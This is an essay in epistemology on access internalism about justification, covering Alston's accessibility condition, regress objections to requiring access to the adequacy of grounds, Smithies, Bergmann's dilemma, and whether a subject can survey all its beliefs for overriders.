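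Alston's explanation starts from the practice of challenging beliefs. He thinks that in a society where nobody asked others for reasons or critically examined the grounds of their own beliefs, people would have no interest in whether a belief was justified. In his view, people developed the concept because they demand justifications from one another and respond to such demands. They therefore came to think that what justifies a belief is whatever someone could say to answer a challenge successfully. Since a person can cite only what she can find out, the concept came to include a requirement of access.

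Alston distinguishes this from a view he associates with the pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, which deals only with the activity of justifying beliefs. That view immediately implies an access requirement, because nobody can appeal to a consideration she cannot access. But Alston thinks it arbitrarily excludes much of what epistemologists want to know, such as whether ordinary perceptual or religious beliefs are justified when nobody has tried to justify them.

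The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses another argument from the activity of justifying beliefs. If a person is justified in a belief only when she has at some time justified it, then she must once have had access to her reasons. But most justified beliefs have never gone through this process. Even if they all had, it would not follow that the person can still find her reasons now, which access internalists require.

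### Alston's moderate condition

Alston's explanation also supports a less strict requirement. He claims only that the concept of justification developed against the background of a practice of citing grounds, which doesn't imply that people can cite every ground they have. He concludes that a ground has to be the sort of thing people can generally cite, though a particular instance may be inaccessible. He therefore allows a belief to be justified by other beliefs that repression or mental overload keeps from consciousness, and by grounds that are too complicated or pass too quickly for the subject to store and retrieve.

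Alston then asks how accessible justifying grounds must generally be. He considers Ginet's standard too high for human beings. He thinks a standard requiring only that people could in principle find out about the grounds somehow would be too low, since it would let in brain states that nobody yet knows anything about. He settles on "fairly direct accessibility", which means that people must generally be able to notice such grounds by reflecting on their situation, without lengthy research, observation or experiment, although the reflection may take some time. He suspects that this standard can't be made precise, perhaps because the concept of justification isn't precise enough to need it.

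The accessibility condition applies to grounds, not to overriders. Alston says in a note that nothing in his argument requires an overrider to be readily accessible, so the detective's forgotten evidence can still count against her belief.

The condition faces a difficulty because the same ground belongs to several kinds. My experience of Jones's face is a visual experience, and people can usually notice their visual experiences. But the ground of my belief is also a set of cues for recognising a face, and people usually can't specify those. My belief about Jones passes if the relevant kind is visual experience, but if it is facial cues, the belief fails, along with a great many other beliefs about who somebody is. Alston wants such beliefs to pass, and he says that some special feature of the situation may block access to the ground. But people ordinarily recognise faces in this way, so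 my situation has no special feature. His definition of a ground as the features the subject actually took account of also seems to favour facial cues as the relevant kind.

If Alston chooses the broader kinds, the access condition excludes very few of the grounds his definition admits, because he accepts only beliefs and experiences as grounds and people can usually notice both. One possible exception is a sort of belief he describes in another note. He allows that someone who responds to a ground may thereby have a minimal belief that it supports her conclusion, even if she can't consciously consider this belief, assert it or reason from it. People can't generally find such beliefs by reflection, so on his condition these beliefs couldn't justify anything.

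### What the rationale supports

Alston admits that people can be justified without being able to show it, so it is unclear why his rationale supports any requirement of access. If someone can be justified without being able to answer a challenge, it is not obvious why she must be able to find the material for an answer.

An access internalist can point out that finding a ground is easier than presenting it. A child who thinks the kitten is sick may be aware that it isn't running around but unable to offer this as evidence. So Alston's admission is consistent with requiring access. But his reason for requiring it was that people can cite only what they can find. If a justified person need not be able to cite her ground, this reason no longer shows that she must be able to find it.

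Alston's retreat to kinds of ground doesn't fully solve the problem, because the practice that gave rise to a concept need not set conditions on what falls under it. People presumably care about debts because lenders ask for their money back, and a lender usually needs proof to enforce a debt. But a man who borrowed fifty pounds from a friend without witnesses still owes the money, even if the friend has since forgotten about it. A debt need not even be of a kind that lenders can usually prove. Friends may hardly ever be able to prove their loans to one another, but the borrowers still owe the money.

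Alston could appeal instead to the intuition he was trying to explain, but his moderate condition doesn't fit it. He found it incongruous that a person could be justified and have no capacity to find out what justifies her, but this is possible if a repressed belief can justify. A condition requiring her to be able to find at least part of what justifies each of her beliefs would fit the intuition better. It would also allow me to be justified in believing that the man is Jones, but it would exclude some of the repressed grounds that Alston wanted to allow.

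It is also doubtful that the practice of answering challenges favours what the believer herself can find. If a lawyer asks why anyone should trust my identification of Jones, a colleague might say that I have worked with Jones for twenty years and have never mistaken anyone else for him. This is a good answer, though it doesn't mention the cues I recognise him by and doesn't come from me. Challengers also ask whether a person's reasons are any good, so the rationale seems to support requiring access to the adequacy of grounds as much as to the grounds themselves. Alston rejects the requirement of access to adequacy.

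Declan Smithies has since proposed a closer connection, on which justification is the property that makes beliefs "stable under reflection". Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, denies any such connection. He argues that Smithies idealises reflection so much that his account no longer bears on what he wants to explain. Some idealisation is hard to avoid, because real people can reflect on a prejudice and become more convinced of it. But as reflection is idealised further, it has less to do with what a person could say if challenged.

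By 1993 Alston doubted that the people arguing over these requirements all meant the same property by "justification". He noted that even those who deny that justification requires access agree that access is good. If it is good to be able to tell when a belief is justified, it is good to have access to what justifies it. His earlier rationale supports the weaker claim that access is good well. A witness who can say how she recognised Jones is more useful to a jury than one who can't, even if both are equally likely to be right.

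## Whether the subject must also see that its grounds are adequate

A witness may be able to say that she recognised Jones by his limp and red beard without knowing whether that is a good way to recognise him. She has access to her ground, an experience she can recall, but not to its adequacy. Its adequacy depends partly on how many other men in the area limp and have red beards, and she can't find that out by reflection unless she already knows something about it.

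Access internalists disagree about what the subject must have access to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi and others say that people have access to their grounds, while Chisholm, Ginet and Declan Smithies make the stronger claim that people have access to whether they have adequate justification. Alston requires only that grounds be of a kind people can generally find. In *An Internalist Externalism*, he rejects five conditions involving the subject's own view of whether her ground is adequate.

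### Alston's five conditions

An internalist might propose any of the first three conditions as necessary for a justified belief, and either of the last two as sufficient:

- (I) The subject knows, or is justified in believing, that the ground of her belief is adequate.
- (II) She is able, fairly readily and by reflection, to acquire a justified belief that the ground is adequate.
- (III) She has adequate grounds for judging that the ground is adequate, whether or not she is able to make that judgement.
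- (IV) Her belief is based on an accessible ground that she is justified in supposing to be adequate.
- (V) Her belief is based on an accessible ground, and she can fairly readily come to have a justified belief that it is adequate.

Conditions (I) and (IV) belong to perspective internalism and the others to access internalism. Alston leaves out consciousness internalism because he doubts that anyone could plausibly explain what being conscious of a ground's adequacy would involve.

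### The regress of higher-order beliefs

Suppose the witness is justified in believing that she saw Jones. By (I), she must be justified in believing that her experience is an adequate ground for this. That second belief also has a ground, perhaps her memory that nobody else in the area looks like him. So she must be justified in believing that this memory is an adequate ground for the second belief, and this third belief requires a fourth. She would need infinitely many beliefs at once, each about the ground of the one before. Since no human has them, (I) implies that nobody is justified in believing anything.

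Alston sets aside the possibility that a subject knows her ground to be adequate without being justified in believing that it is. On his view of knowledge, this would stop the regress, but an internalist could hardly welcome the result. Suppose Norman had accurate visions of the President, and a second mysterious faculty reliably led him to believe that his visions were accurate. He would satisfy (I), but he would have no more reason to trust the second faculty than the first.

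Condition (II) requires only that the witness be able to form the second belief. If she did form it, she would have to be able to form the third, and so on. So she needs infinitely many possible beliefs but not infinitely many actual ones, and Alston doesn't think this is clearly beyond human beings. People can add one to any number they have reached, though nobody has counted all the numbers.

He may be too generous here. Suppose the tenth belief in the series is the most complicated one the witness can form. Since she can't form an eleventh, her tenth belief would not satisfy (II), so it would not be justified. Since she then can't acquire a justified tenth belief, her ninth would not be justified either. The same reasoning applies all the way down to her original belief about Jones, however high the limit is. Bergmann also thinks that requiring only the ability is little improvement. Hasan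 (2011) explains in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism* that Bergmann thinks this because people can't make judgements of endlessly increasing complexity.

A defender of (II) could say that the thoughts need not become more complicated, because the witness can think of each belief as "that last one". But the witness would still have to find a justification at every step, and after a few dozen steps she would probably have forgotten what she was trying to justify.

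### A child, a doctor and a maple tree

Alston rejects (II) for the simpler reason that many people with justified beliefs lack the ability it requires. A small child who sees her ball under a chair is surely justified in believing it is there, but she can't even ask whether her visual experience is an adequate ground. Alston fears that the same is true of many adults.

People who can ask whether their grounds are adequate may still be unable to reach a justified answer. Alston thinks beliefs about whether a ground is adequate need adequate grounds, like any other beliefs. To be justified in thinking her ground adequate, a person would need evidence that beliefs like hers are usually true when they have grounds like hers.

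Belief on authority shows how demanding this is. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a mole is harmless. The patient has learned to recognise the marks of competence in medicine, and they do indicate expertise, so in Alston's view he is justified in believing the doctor. But very few people could, just by reflecting, come up with adequate evidence that a particular authority is reliable. The patient could mention the doctor's degree, but to say how often people with that degree are right about moles, he would probably have to rely on what other authorities had told him. So (II) implies that people are rarely justified in believing what experts tell them.

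Condition (III) doesn't require any such ability. A child could satisfy it without having the concept of adequacy, provided she had the right evidence. Alston tests the condition on his belief that there is a maple tree near his study window, and doubts that he has enough evidence to show that his visual experience is an adequate ground for this belief. He thinks he can overcome the circularity of relying largely on eyesight for evidence that eyesight is reliable. His objection is that people don't seem to store enough observations to support the claim that normal sensory experience is an adequate ground for beliefs about their surroundings. Their experience strengthens their tendency to believe this claim, but that is different from having enough evidence for it.

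This objection is weaker than the one to (II). An adult has reached for thousands of things that she saw and found them there, and (III) doesn't require her to recall the occasions. If forgotten speeches and votes can support a belief about Republicans, as Alston allows, forgotten successes in reaching for things may also support a judgement about eyesight. But a baby who has only just begun to recognise things has had hardly any such successes. If her perceptual beliefs are justified, (III) is not necessary for justification.

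Alston's own access requirement applies only to kinds of ground, so an internalist might similarly require only that people generally satisfy one of these conditions. Alston answers that even this would be too demanding. It isn't generally true, for example, that people with justified beliefs can readily arrive at a justified view of whether their grounds are adequate.

### Being justified in thinking the ground adequate

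The man whose local newspapers make up their match reports has an inadequate ground for believing that the home team won. But if he has good reason to think the newspapers are honest, many people would call his belief justified. Condition (IV) gives this result, because it requires only that he be justified in supposing that his ground is adequate.

(IV) doesn't lead to a regress, because it is meant only as a sufficient condition for justification, and beliefs might be justified in other ways. But as Alston points out in a note, an internalist who allows other ways gives up what made the position distinctively internalist.

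Alston's main objection concerns what "justified" means in (IV). The word might have his own sense, on which a justified belief is likely to be true. Then someone who is justified in thinking her ground adequate probably has an adequate ground, and her original belief is probably true too, though some support is lost, as in any chain of grounds. But the internalist is now requiring beliefs about adequacy to have grounds that are actually adequate, while refusing to require this of other beliefs, and Alston sees no motivation for the difference. If the internalist instead says that beliefs about adequacy are justified when a reliable process produces them, the position is even less internalist.

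Alternatively, the internalist might use a notion of justification unconnected to whether a belief is likely to be true. Perhaps the newspaper reader is justified in trusting the reports because he has done his intellectual duty. He can then satisfy (IV) even if beliefs based on his newspapers are no more likely to be true than guesses. Alston thinks justification must make a belief likely to be true, so he concludes that (IV) is not sufficient. Since (V) is weaker than (IV), it isn't sufficient either.

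The argument depends on that last premise, which many internalists deny. Anyone who thinks that the victim of Descartes's deceiver has justified beliefs already accepts that justified beliefs can be almost all false, and even likely to be false in the victim's circumstances. They can consistently take the second option. But they then have to explain why justification is worth having for someone who wants to believe truths, and they can't say that it makes a belief likely to be true.

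### Reasons to think a belief true

In 1985 BonJour gave an especially explicit version of the demand for access to adequacy. As Declan Smithies, in *Why Justification Matters*, reports it, a belief is justified only if the subject has an argument of this form:

1. The belief has a certain feature.
2. Beliefs with that feature are highly likely to be true.
3. So the belief is highly likely to be true.

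The subject must believe the premises and be justified in believing them. Norman, for example, might have such an argument if he were justified in believing that his belief about the President came from clairvoyance and that clairvoyant beliefs are highly likely to be true.

This requirement is attractive because someone without such an argument seems to have no reason to prefer her belief to a guess. BonJour also used it against foundationalism, because no belief is basic if every belief depends on premises like these. But the requirement is a more detailed form of (I) and leads to the same regress, because the two premises need arguments of their own. It also implies that small children have no justified beliefs.

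In a review of Bergmann's *Justification Without Awareness*, Richard Fumerton expresses the internalist's dissatisfaction without requiring an argument. He proposes a test for theories of justification. Suppose a person meets a theory's conditions but cannot discover that she does. If meeting them leaves her no more assured that her belief is true, the theory has not identified an interesting kind of justification. Fumerton thinks all externalist theories fail this test. Alston, who calls justified beliefs about adequacy "icing on the cake", could reply that assurance is a further benefit.

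Fumerton's own theory explains how someone could have assurance without a regress. Suppose I have a headache and think that I have one. My thought is justified without inference if I am directly acquainted with the headache, with the thought, and with the correspondence between them. To be acquainted with something is to have the thing itself before one's mind. Acquaintance is not a belief, so it doesn't need to be justified. It also gives me more than access to my ground, because I am aware of the correspondence between the headache and my thought. Fumerton says a person in this position feels no need for further knowledge about her justification. He doesn't classify his theory as access internalism, because it doesn't require her to have access to the fact that she is justified.

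This works for headaches but not directly for maple trees. I could have the same visual experience with no tree there, so having the experience before my mind is not the same as having the tree before it. Hasan, who defends Fumerton, says that beliefs about such things would require principles of reasoning that people can justify a priori (without relying on experience), which he admits is much more complicated. Fumerton doesn't think a theory is automatically mistaken if it implies that people lack good reasons for their beliefs about the external world. Most people will find that implication hard to accept, even in return for the assurance he describes.

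### Smithies on having justification to believe

Smithies argues that Alston's position is unstable. Alston connected justification with the practice of challenging beliefs, and he elsewhere described a justified belief as one that could survive critical reflection. But I can't use reflection to decide which of my perceptual beliefs to keep if I can tell which experiences I am having and can't tell which beliefs they justify. Smithies quotes Alston making this point.

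Smithies's alternative concerns propositional justification. If Jp means that the subject has justification to believe that p, whether or not she believes it, his principle is that Jp holds if and only if JJp holds. In other words, people have justification to believe something exactly when they have justification to believe that they have it. He argues for it as follows:

1. A person has justification to believe that p if and only if she would believe that p after ideal critical reflection.
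2. She would believe that p after ideal critical reflection if and only if she has justification to believe that she has justification to believe that p.
3. So Jp holds if and only if JJp holds.

The second step follows from Smithies's definition of ideal reflection, on which a person believes something exactly when they have justification to believe that they have justification to believe it. He admits that this explains justification partly in terms of justification. But he says that the first step is still a substantial claim, because beliefs formed in this way might have turned out not to be justified.

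The principle generates an infinite series, since Jp implies JJp, which implies JJJp, and so on. But it doesn't require the subject to believe any of them. Someone who sees that a table has four legs has justification to believe that it has fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on forever, and this isn't usually seen as a problem. Smithies likewise regards his series as harmless. Egeland Harouny (2020) agrees in *Internalism and the Nature of Justification* that internalism is most plausible as a view about propositional justification.

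In the case of the table, a single observation supports the whole series. Smithies can say something similar because he assumes that principles about what justifies what are a priori. If they are, someone looking at a maple needs only introspection to identify her experience and a priori principles to determine what it justifies. She doesn't need new evidence at each level. But in Alston's sense of adequacy, whether her experience is a good ground depends on the world. She would need evidence that the experience is a reliable sign of maples, then evidence that this evidence is reliable, and eventually she would have no more evidence to offer. Smithies's principle resembles (III), which also requires grounds rather than beliefs. It avoids both the regress and Alston's doubts about the maple tree, but only because it doesn't require evidence of reliability.

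Its treatment of unsophisticated subjects is less convincing. A baby can't believe that she has justification, so Smithies has to say that people can have justification to believe things they are unable to believe. He points out that drugs, brainwashing or mental illness can prevent people from believing what they have justification to believe. The inability excuses them from blame but doesn't take away their justification. That is plausible for an adult who would understand the proposition if he were well, but less so for a baby, who has never had the concept of justification.

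Smithies says that the baby would form the higher-order beliefs if her abilities were sufficiently idealised. But a baby with the abilities of an ideal epistemologist would be a very different creature, and it is unclear why that creature's conclusions should show what the actual baby has justification to believe. Smithies also accepts that everyone has justification to believe all the a priori truths of logic, mathematics and philosophy, which implies that the baby has justification to believe Fermat's Last Theorem. His principle allows babies to have justified beliefs because it no longer requires the subject to be able to find anything out, so it is odd to call it a requirement of access.

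Carmichael's *A New Problem for Internalism* raises a different objection to the idea that people can know by reflection that they have justification. Suppose I am looking at a tree in the quad but, out of curiosity, I suspend judgement about whether it is there. By reflecting, I come to know that I have justification to believe that there is a tree, and from this I conclude that there is one. If all goes well, I now know by reflection alone that the tree is there, which Carmichael considers absurd.

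The argument assumes that knowing I have justification for a belief can itself justify the belief. Carmichael supports this with an example. If I learn that my neighbour is justified in believing there is a rabbit in his yard, I have some reason to believe it too, even if I don't know what his evidence is. But in that case I learn of evidence I didn't have, while in the quad my only evidence is an experience I already had. The conclusion is also less absurd than it sounds, because reflection here includes introspecting a visual experience, which I have only because I am looking at the tree.

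### Bergmann's dilemma

In *Justification Without Awareness* (2006), Bergmann uses the regress and the case of Norman to pose a dilemma for any internalism that requires awareness of a justifier. He calls this awareness "strong" if it includes judging the justifier relevant to the belief's truth or justification, and "weak" if it doesn't. In his view, if strong awareness is required, nobody is justified in believing anything. He also thinks that requiring only weak awareness deprives internalism of its main motivation, which is that the truth of a justified belief shouldn't be an accident from the subject's perspective.

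An internalist who requires strong awareness must also require the judgement of relevance to be justified. If a man thinks that his horoscope is relevant to his finances, that doesn't help justify his belief that he will come into money. The subject must then be aware of something that justifies the judgement, and judge that to be relevant too, and so on. Bergmann thinks this regress arises even if the judgement falls short of a full belief, because it would be strange to require justification for beliefs but not for applying concepts.

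To show the problem with weak awareness, Bergmann describes Jack, who correctly believes there is a large white ball in front of him. A normal visual experience causes the belief, and Jack is aware of the experience. But he doesn't think of it as having anything to do with the truth of his belief. According to Bergmann, someone who thinks Norman's belief is only accidentally true from Norman's own perspective should say the same about Jack's.

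Smithies replies that internalists can require a counterpart of strong awareness that concerns only propositional justification. The subject must have justification to believe that she has justification, but she doesn't have to judge that she does. This avoids the regress if his view of a priori principles is right. He also thinks it explains what is wrong with Norman's belief, since Norman has no justification to believe that he has justification for it. But this doesn't follow from Smithies's principle that one has justification to believe something if and only if one has justification to believe that one does, because the principle would also be true if Norman had both justifications. Smithies needs a separate reason to deny that Norman has either, for example that nothing Norman can introspect supports a belief about where the President is.

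Hasan replies to the objection about weak awareness by appealing to Fumerton's theory. Suppose Jack has an experience of red, believes that he is having it, and is acquainted with the correspondence between the belief and the experience. Bergmann objects that Jack might still conceive of the experience as no more relevant to his belief than a mild pain in his left knee. Hasan says this could mean two things. One is that Jack has no thoughts about relevance at all. In that case he is still directly aware of everything that makes his belief true, and it is hard to see what a judgement of relevance would add.

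Jack might instead believe that the experience is irrelevant. If this belief removes his justification, it acts as an overrider, which is consistent with the acquaintance having given him justification in the first place. If an unjustified belief can't act as an overrider, and this one is unjustified, then he keeps his original justification.

Hasan's reply succeeds if people can be acquainted with a correspondence without applying concepts to it. Bergmann finds this a little difficult to understand but grants it for the sake of argument. But the reply covers only Jack's belief about his own experience, not his belief about the ball. Blake McAllister's *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism* extends the strategy to beliefs like the one about the ball by appealing to "seemings", experiences that present something as true. When it seems to Jack that there is a ball, he feels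 as though he were directly aware of that fact, whether or not he is. McAllister argues that this feeling is enough to stop the belief from being accidentally true from Jack's perspective, provided he has no reason to doubt it.

This gives the right verdict about the ball, but it would also apply to Norman if his clairvoyance made it vividly seem to him that the President was in New York. If he had no reason for doubt, he would be justified, even without evidence that such seemings are reliable. Internalists who follow BonJour in demanding a reason to think the belief likely to be true will not be satisfied with that.

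## Whether a subject can survey everything it justifiably believes

On McAllister's view, Jack is justified in believing that there is a ball in front of him only if he has no reason to doubt it. Suppose he read last month that the gallery he is visiting projects three-dimensional images of balls, and he hasn't thought about it since. He has a reason to doubt his belief but may not notice that he has it.

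Alston's theory includes a similar condition, that the subject's perspective contain no overrider. He calls this an internalist feature because it depends on the subject's perspective and not on how the world is. But he adds that it is "not of the AI sort", where "AI" stands for accessibility internalism, his name for access internalism.

This follows from his limiting the access requirement to grounds. He doesn't discuss whether people could survey their whole perspective if they tried. If they can't, there is a further argument for separating the two kinds of internalism:

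1. Whether a belief is justified all things considered depends on the subject's whole stock of knowledge and justified belief, since any item in it might be an overrider.
2. People can't call up that whole stock on demand and check it for overriders.
3. So a person may be unable to find out by reflection whether her belief has an overrider, even though this depends only on her perspective.
4. So justification can depend on a condition that is internal to her perspective but not accessible to her.

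The first premise comes from Alston. *Externalism*, a book chapter on theories of justification, uses a betting example to show how much one justified belief can matter. A horse called Blindsight wins a fifth of his races, but only one in a hundred when he is injured. A bettor should use the probability prob(*x* wins / *x* = Blindsight & K), where K is the conjunction of everything she is justified in believing. Most of K, such as beliefs about the horse's colour and his owner's name, makes no difference. But if K includes the belief that he is injured, the probability falls from 1/5 to 1/100. If she heard about the injury on Monday and overlooks it on Saturday, that belief is still in K, so she isn't justified in giving him a one-in-five chance.

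The second premise is a claim about human psychology. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) argues that a person has too many beliefs even to list.

### What a survey would require

The claim that people can survey their beliefs could mean any of three things:

- They can recall each item when something prompts them to.
- They can recall all the items together.
- They can tell that no item, alone or combined with others, is an overrider.

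People can recall much of what they know when prompted. If a friend asks the bettor whether Blindsight is injured, she may say yes at once. But if nobody asks, she has to think of the question herself, which she is unlikely to do unless she already has the injury in mind. Cherniak raises the general puzzle of how anyone can decide to recall a specific item without already having it available.

Recalling everything together is neither necessary nor sufficient for ruling out an overrider. An accountant can check a ledger of ten thousand entries by going through them in order, with only a few in mind at a time. A person can also have all the relevant propositions in mind and still miss a conflict between them. Gottlob Frege worked for years with the axioms of his system of logic before Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

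The survey argument must therefore show that people can't always tell when nothing they know or justifiably believe is an overrider. Limits on recall matter only because they help explain this inability.

An access internalist might answer that a person can rule out overriders without going through her beliefs one by one. I am confident that I have never been to Peru, although I haven't searched my memories for a visit, because I would surely remember one. Likewise, a person might reason that if she knew of anything against her belief, she would have thought of it by now.

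People can have justified beliefs about a set of beliefs too large to list. Cherniak discusses the preface paradox, in which a person says that at least some of her beliefs are false. This makes her beliefs inconsistent, since they can't all be true if one of them is that some are false. It would be irrational to say "p, but one of my beliefs is false" if p were one's only other belief, but Cherniak thinks it is much more reasonable for someone with a vast number of beliefs. If she has 100,000 beliefs and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, she should expect about a hundred to be false, and she can know this without knowing which ones they are.

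Such reasoning may often lead people to conclude correctly that they have no overrider, but it fails when they have overlooked one. The detective who has forgotten the evidence clearing the butler can also say that she would have remembered anything important. Her perspective includes an overrider, but reflection may only strengthen her conviction that it doesn't. So whether she has an overrider isn't directly recognisable to her in Ginet's sense. An access internalist could require only that reflection usually gets the right answer, but would then have to accept that some people can't discover by reflection that their beliefs are unjustified.

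### Being in the perspective and depending on it

Perspective internalism doesn't usually allow the absence of overriders to justify a belief, because the subject seldom has a view about whether there are any. When I see a cup on the table, I don't normally also believe that nothing I know casts doubt on there being a cup. The absence of overriders is a fact about my perspective, but I need not know or believe it.

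A perspective internalist could insist that I must know or justifiably believe that I have no overriders. But this belief could itself have an overrider, such as a justified belief that my memory is poor. So I would also need a justified belief that nothing overrides it, and so on. Alston found the same kind of regress in the requirement that people be justified in believing their grounds adequate.

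It is therefore better to treat the absence of overriders as a condition that a justified belief must meet than as one of the things that justify it. The survey argument then shows that a subject may lack access to whether she meets this condition, even when that depends only on her perspective.

Repressed beliefs are a simpler way to separate the two kinds of internalism, and the example works however few other beliefs a person has. A man might distrust his brother's promises because of a repressed but justified belief that his brother once stole from him. That belief may justify his distrust even though he can't find it by reflection. This shows that perspective internalism doesn't entail access internalism, provided that he still believes what he has repressed.

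Someone might dispute that proviso by saying that if a person can't bring an item to mind when he needs it, he doesn't believe it at that moment. His perspective would then contain only what is accessible. Cherniak considers a similar response to the case of Smith, who holds a lighted match near the opening of a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith isn't suicidal, and he knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame. He fails to connect the two beliefs because he is thinking of the match only as a source of light.

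Cherniak rejects the suggestion that Smith temporarily lacks one of these beliefs. People often act against a belief and then in line with it a moment later. If each lapse meant the belief had gone, they would constantly be changing their minds about things we would ordinarily say they had a settled view on. It is simpler to say that Smith believed all along that flames ignite petrol but didn't think of it.

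This is convincing for Smith, who would have answered correctly if someone had asked him about flames and petrol. It is less clear that a person still believes something that no reminder would bring back to mind. But the survey argument needs only overriders like Jack's magazine article, which he could recall with the right prompt but may not find by reflecting on the ball.

### Retrieving the beliefs

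Cherniak bases his claim about the size of the task on a two-part model of memory from experimental psychology. Short-term memory contains what a person is currently thinking about, consciously or not. It holds about six meaningful units, such as randomly chosen words, and loses each in less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has practically unlimited capacity and contains almost everything she believes. In the traditional version of the model, beliefs in long-term memory are inert, so she must retrieve them into short-term memory before she can reason from them or compare them.

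Suppose someone has 100,000 beliefs and can retrieve and consider one every second. Going through them all would take about 28 hours without sleep. If she formed only one new belief a minute during that time, she would have nearly 1,700 more to check at the end.

The survey could also change the beliefs she started with. On some of the accounts that Cherniak describes, people remember by reconstructing what they learned out of fragments, rather than by retrieving fixed copies. He also cites the psychologist W. J. McGuire's work on the "Socratic effect", in which asking people to state logically related beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent. Alston's account concerns justification when a belief is formed, so her survey would have to establish what her perspective contained then. Correcting an inconsistency improves her beliefs, but it may leave her unable to say whether an earlier belief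 had an overrider when she formed it.

Better memory wouldn't solve the problem. Cherniak points out that someone who retained everything would find it even harder to locate a particular item, because she would have more to search through. Attempting a complete search usually wouldn't make sense either, because it would take time away from more valuable activities. He allows that a simpler creature with few beliefs and a fast search procedure could search them all, so the second premise of the survey argument doesn't apply to every possible believer.

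The mind may check for conflicts in the background, since people sometimes feel that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Cherniak notes that some theories allow long-term memory to combine new information with what it already holds, so its contents aren't entirely inert. But on these theories, processing there is still much more limited than in short-term memory. And the absence of a warning shows that there is no overrider only if the background process is reliable, which is hard to establish by reflection.

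### Checking how they fit together

Retrieving every belief would still not be enough to identify every overrider, because an overrider can consist of several beliefs that are harmless separately. For example, neither the butler's train arriving at ten nor the murder taking place at nine is evidence of his innocence by itself, but together they may clear him.

A person with 100,000 beliefs has about five billion pairs of beliefs. Checking one pair per second against the belief in question, she would need around 158 years to check them all. Some overriders involve three or more beliefs, and one made up of a dozen unrelated facts would not fit into her short-term memory unless she found a way to group them.

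Testing for logical consistency can be harder still. Suppose a person's beliefs are built up from basic propositions with words such as "and", "or" and "not". A truth table lists every way of assigning "true" or "false" to those basic propositions, and her beliefs are consistent if at least one line of the table makes all of them true. Each additional basic proposition doubles the number of lines, so 100 basic propositions give 2^100 lines, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion lines a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

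This calculation applies to one slow method. Computers can use shortcuts to test many large sets of propositions quickly, and people can often see immediately that two beliefs conflict. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Testing consistency belongs to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify once found. If every problem in NP were also quick to solve, such a method would exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it is a famous but unproved conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, the class of problems that are quick to solve.

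These difficulties could support the survey argument, but they could also cast doubt on its first premise. Suppose a careful student multiplies two large numbers, checks her work twice and still gets the wrong answer. The rules of arithmetic she knows imply that her answer is false. In Alston's terms, she knows something that is strongly indicative of its falsity, so her belief seems to have an overrider. But most people would say she was justified in believing it, because she could not have been expected to see the mistake.

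*Externalism* makes a similar observation about betting. Suppose you offer odds of 2:1 that a coin will land heads and also that it will land tails. If someone bets fifty cents against you each way, you win fifty cents on one bet and lose a dollar on the other, whichever side comes up. Some philosophers conclude that it is irrational to have degrees of belief that allow such a guaranteed loss. But if you were betting on all your beliefs at once, you might need an extensive mathematical investigation to discover the problem. According to *Externalism*, this mistake doesn't automatically make you irrational.

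Alston could accept this by saying that a known fact is an overrider only if the subject could fairly easily see its bearing on her belief once she had it in mind. The student's belief would then be justified. The detective's would not, because if somebody reminded her of her forgotten evidence, she would immediately see that it mattered. Overriding would then depend partly on what the subject can work out, but she still need not be able to find the overrider herself. The survey argument is therefore stronger when it relies on how hard it is to retrieve beliefs than when it relies on how hard it is to compute their consequences.

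### The problem for coherentism

The computational difficulties matter more for coherentists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* includes versions of coherentism on which a whole set of beliefs must form a coherent system. When that set is everything the subject believes, she must survey all her beliefs to find out whether one of them has any justification, not only whether something overrides that justification.

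This is awkward for BonJour's earlier theory, which combined coherentism with a demand that the subject have access to what justifies her belief. To appeal to coherence, she must have some idea of what her belief system contains. She can't justify that idea by showing that it coheres with her other beliefs, since she would already have to know what those were. BonJour therefore relied on a presumption that people's grasp of their own belief systems is approximately correct.

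The presumption is a reasonable starting point for someone examining her beliefs. A historian can set out her main beliefs about the causes of a war without proving that she really holds them. But even if her list is complete and accurate, she still has to determine whether the beliefs cohere, and Kornblith objected that people can't do this. If coherence includes logical consistency, the truth-table calculation shows why a correct list of one's beliefs may be of little help.

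On Cherniak's account of memory, large belief sets are also very likely to be inconsistent, because people store beliefs in separate "files" and tend to notice conflicts within a file more easily than conflicts between files. So if justification required perfect consistency across the whole system, probably nobody would have any justified beliefs. Coherentists can avoid this result by saying that coherence comes in degrees and that a small inconsistency in one area does little damage elsewhere. For example, a person who is confused about tax law can still have very coherent beliefs about her garden.

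Treating coherence as a matter of degree allows for justified beliefs but doesn't give a person access to what justifies them. To know how coherent her whole system is, she would still need to know how many conflicts it contains and how serious they are. Examining a small part could at best give her an estimate. Kornblith's objection doesn't threaten a coherentist who drops the access requirement and says that beliefs are justified if they cohere, whether or not anyone can tell. But BonJour wanted the subject to have a reason to think her belief true, and a degree of coherence that she can't determine doesn't give her one.

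In 1999 Goldman used stored beliefs to argue against internalism more generally. Internalists usually allow stored beliefs to justify, to avoid the problem that such beliefs create for the awareness view. But if justification depends on all of a subject's stored beliefs, and she must be able to determine whether she is justified, then she must be able to retrieve them all, which people can't do.

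The argument works well against a theory that combines these two requirements. It is less effective against a foundationalist who thinks that a headache can justify a belief by itself, because the subject has to retrieve very little to find this ground. But the foundationalist still faces the survey problem if she says that overriders can come from anywhere and that the subject must be able to tell whether she has any. Feldman and Conee's mentalism avoids both difficulties because it doesn't require access.

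### Restricting the search to relevant beliefs

An access internalist could reply that a subject doesn't need to search all of its beliefs. To decide whether there is milk in the fridge, I may need to remember whether I finished it at breakfast, but I can ignore what I know about the French Revolution. If only relevant beliefs can be overriders, perhaps a short search is enough.

Human memory works roughly like this. Cherniak compares it to a filing system in which people keep items on the same subject together and search only the files that seem promising. Suppose the person with 100,000 beliefs divides them equally among 1,000 files. At one belief a second, she can search a file in less than two minutes. With only ten files, each would take nearly three hours. Smaller files are quicker to search, but she is more likely to look in the wrong one. Nesting files inside one another reduces this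 problem but doesn't eliminate it.

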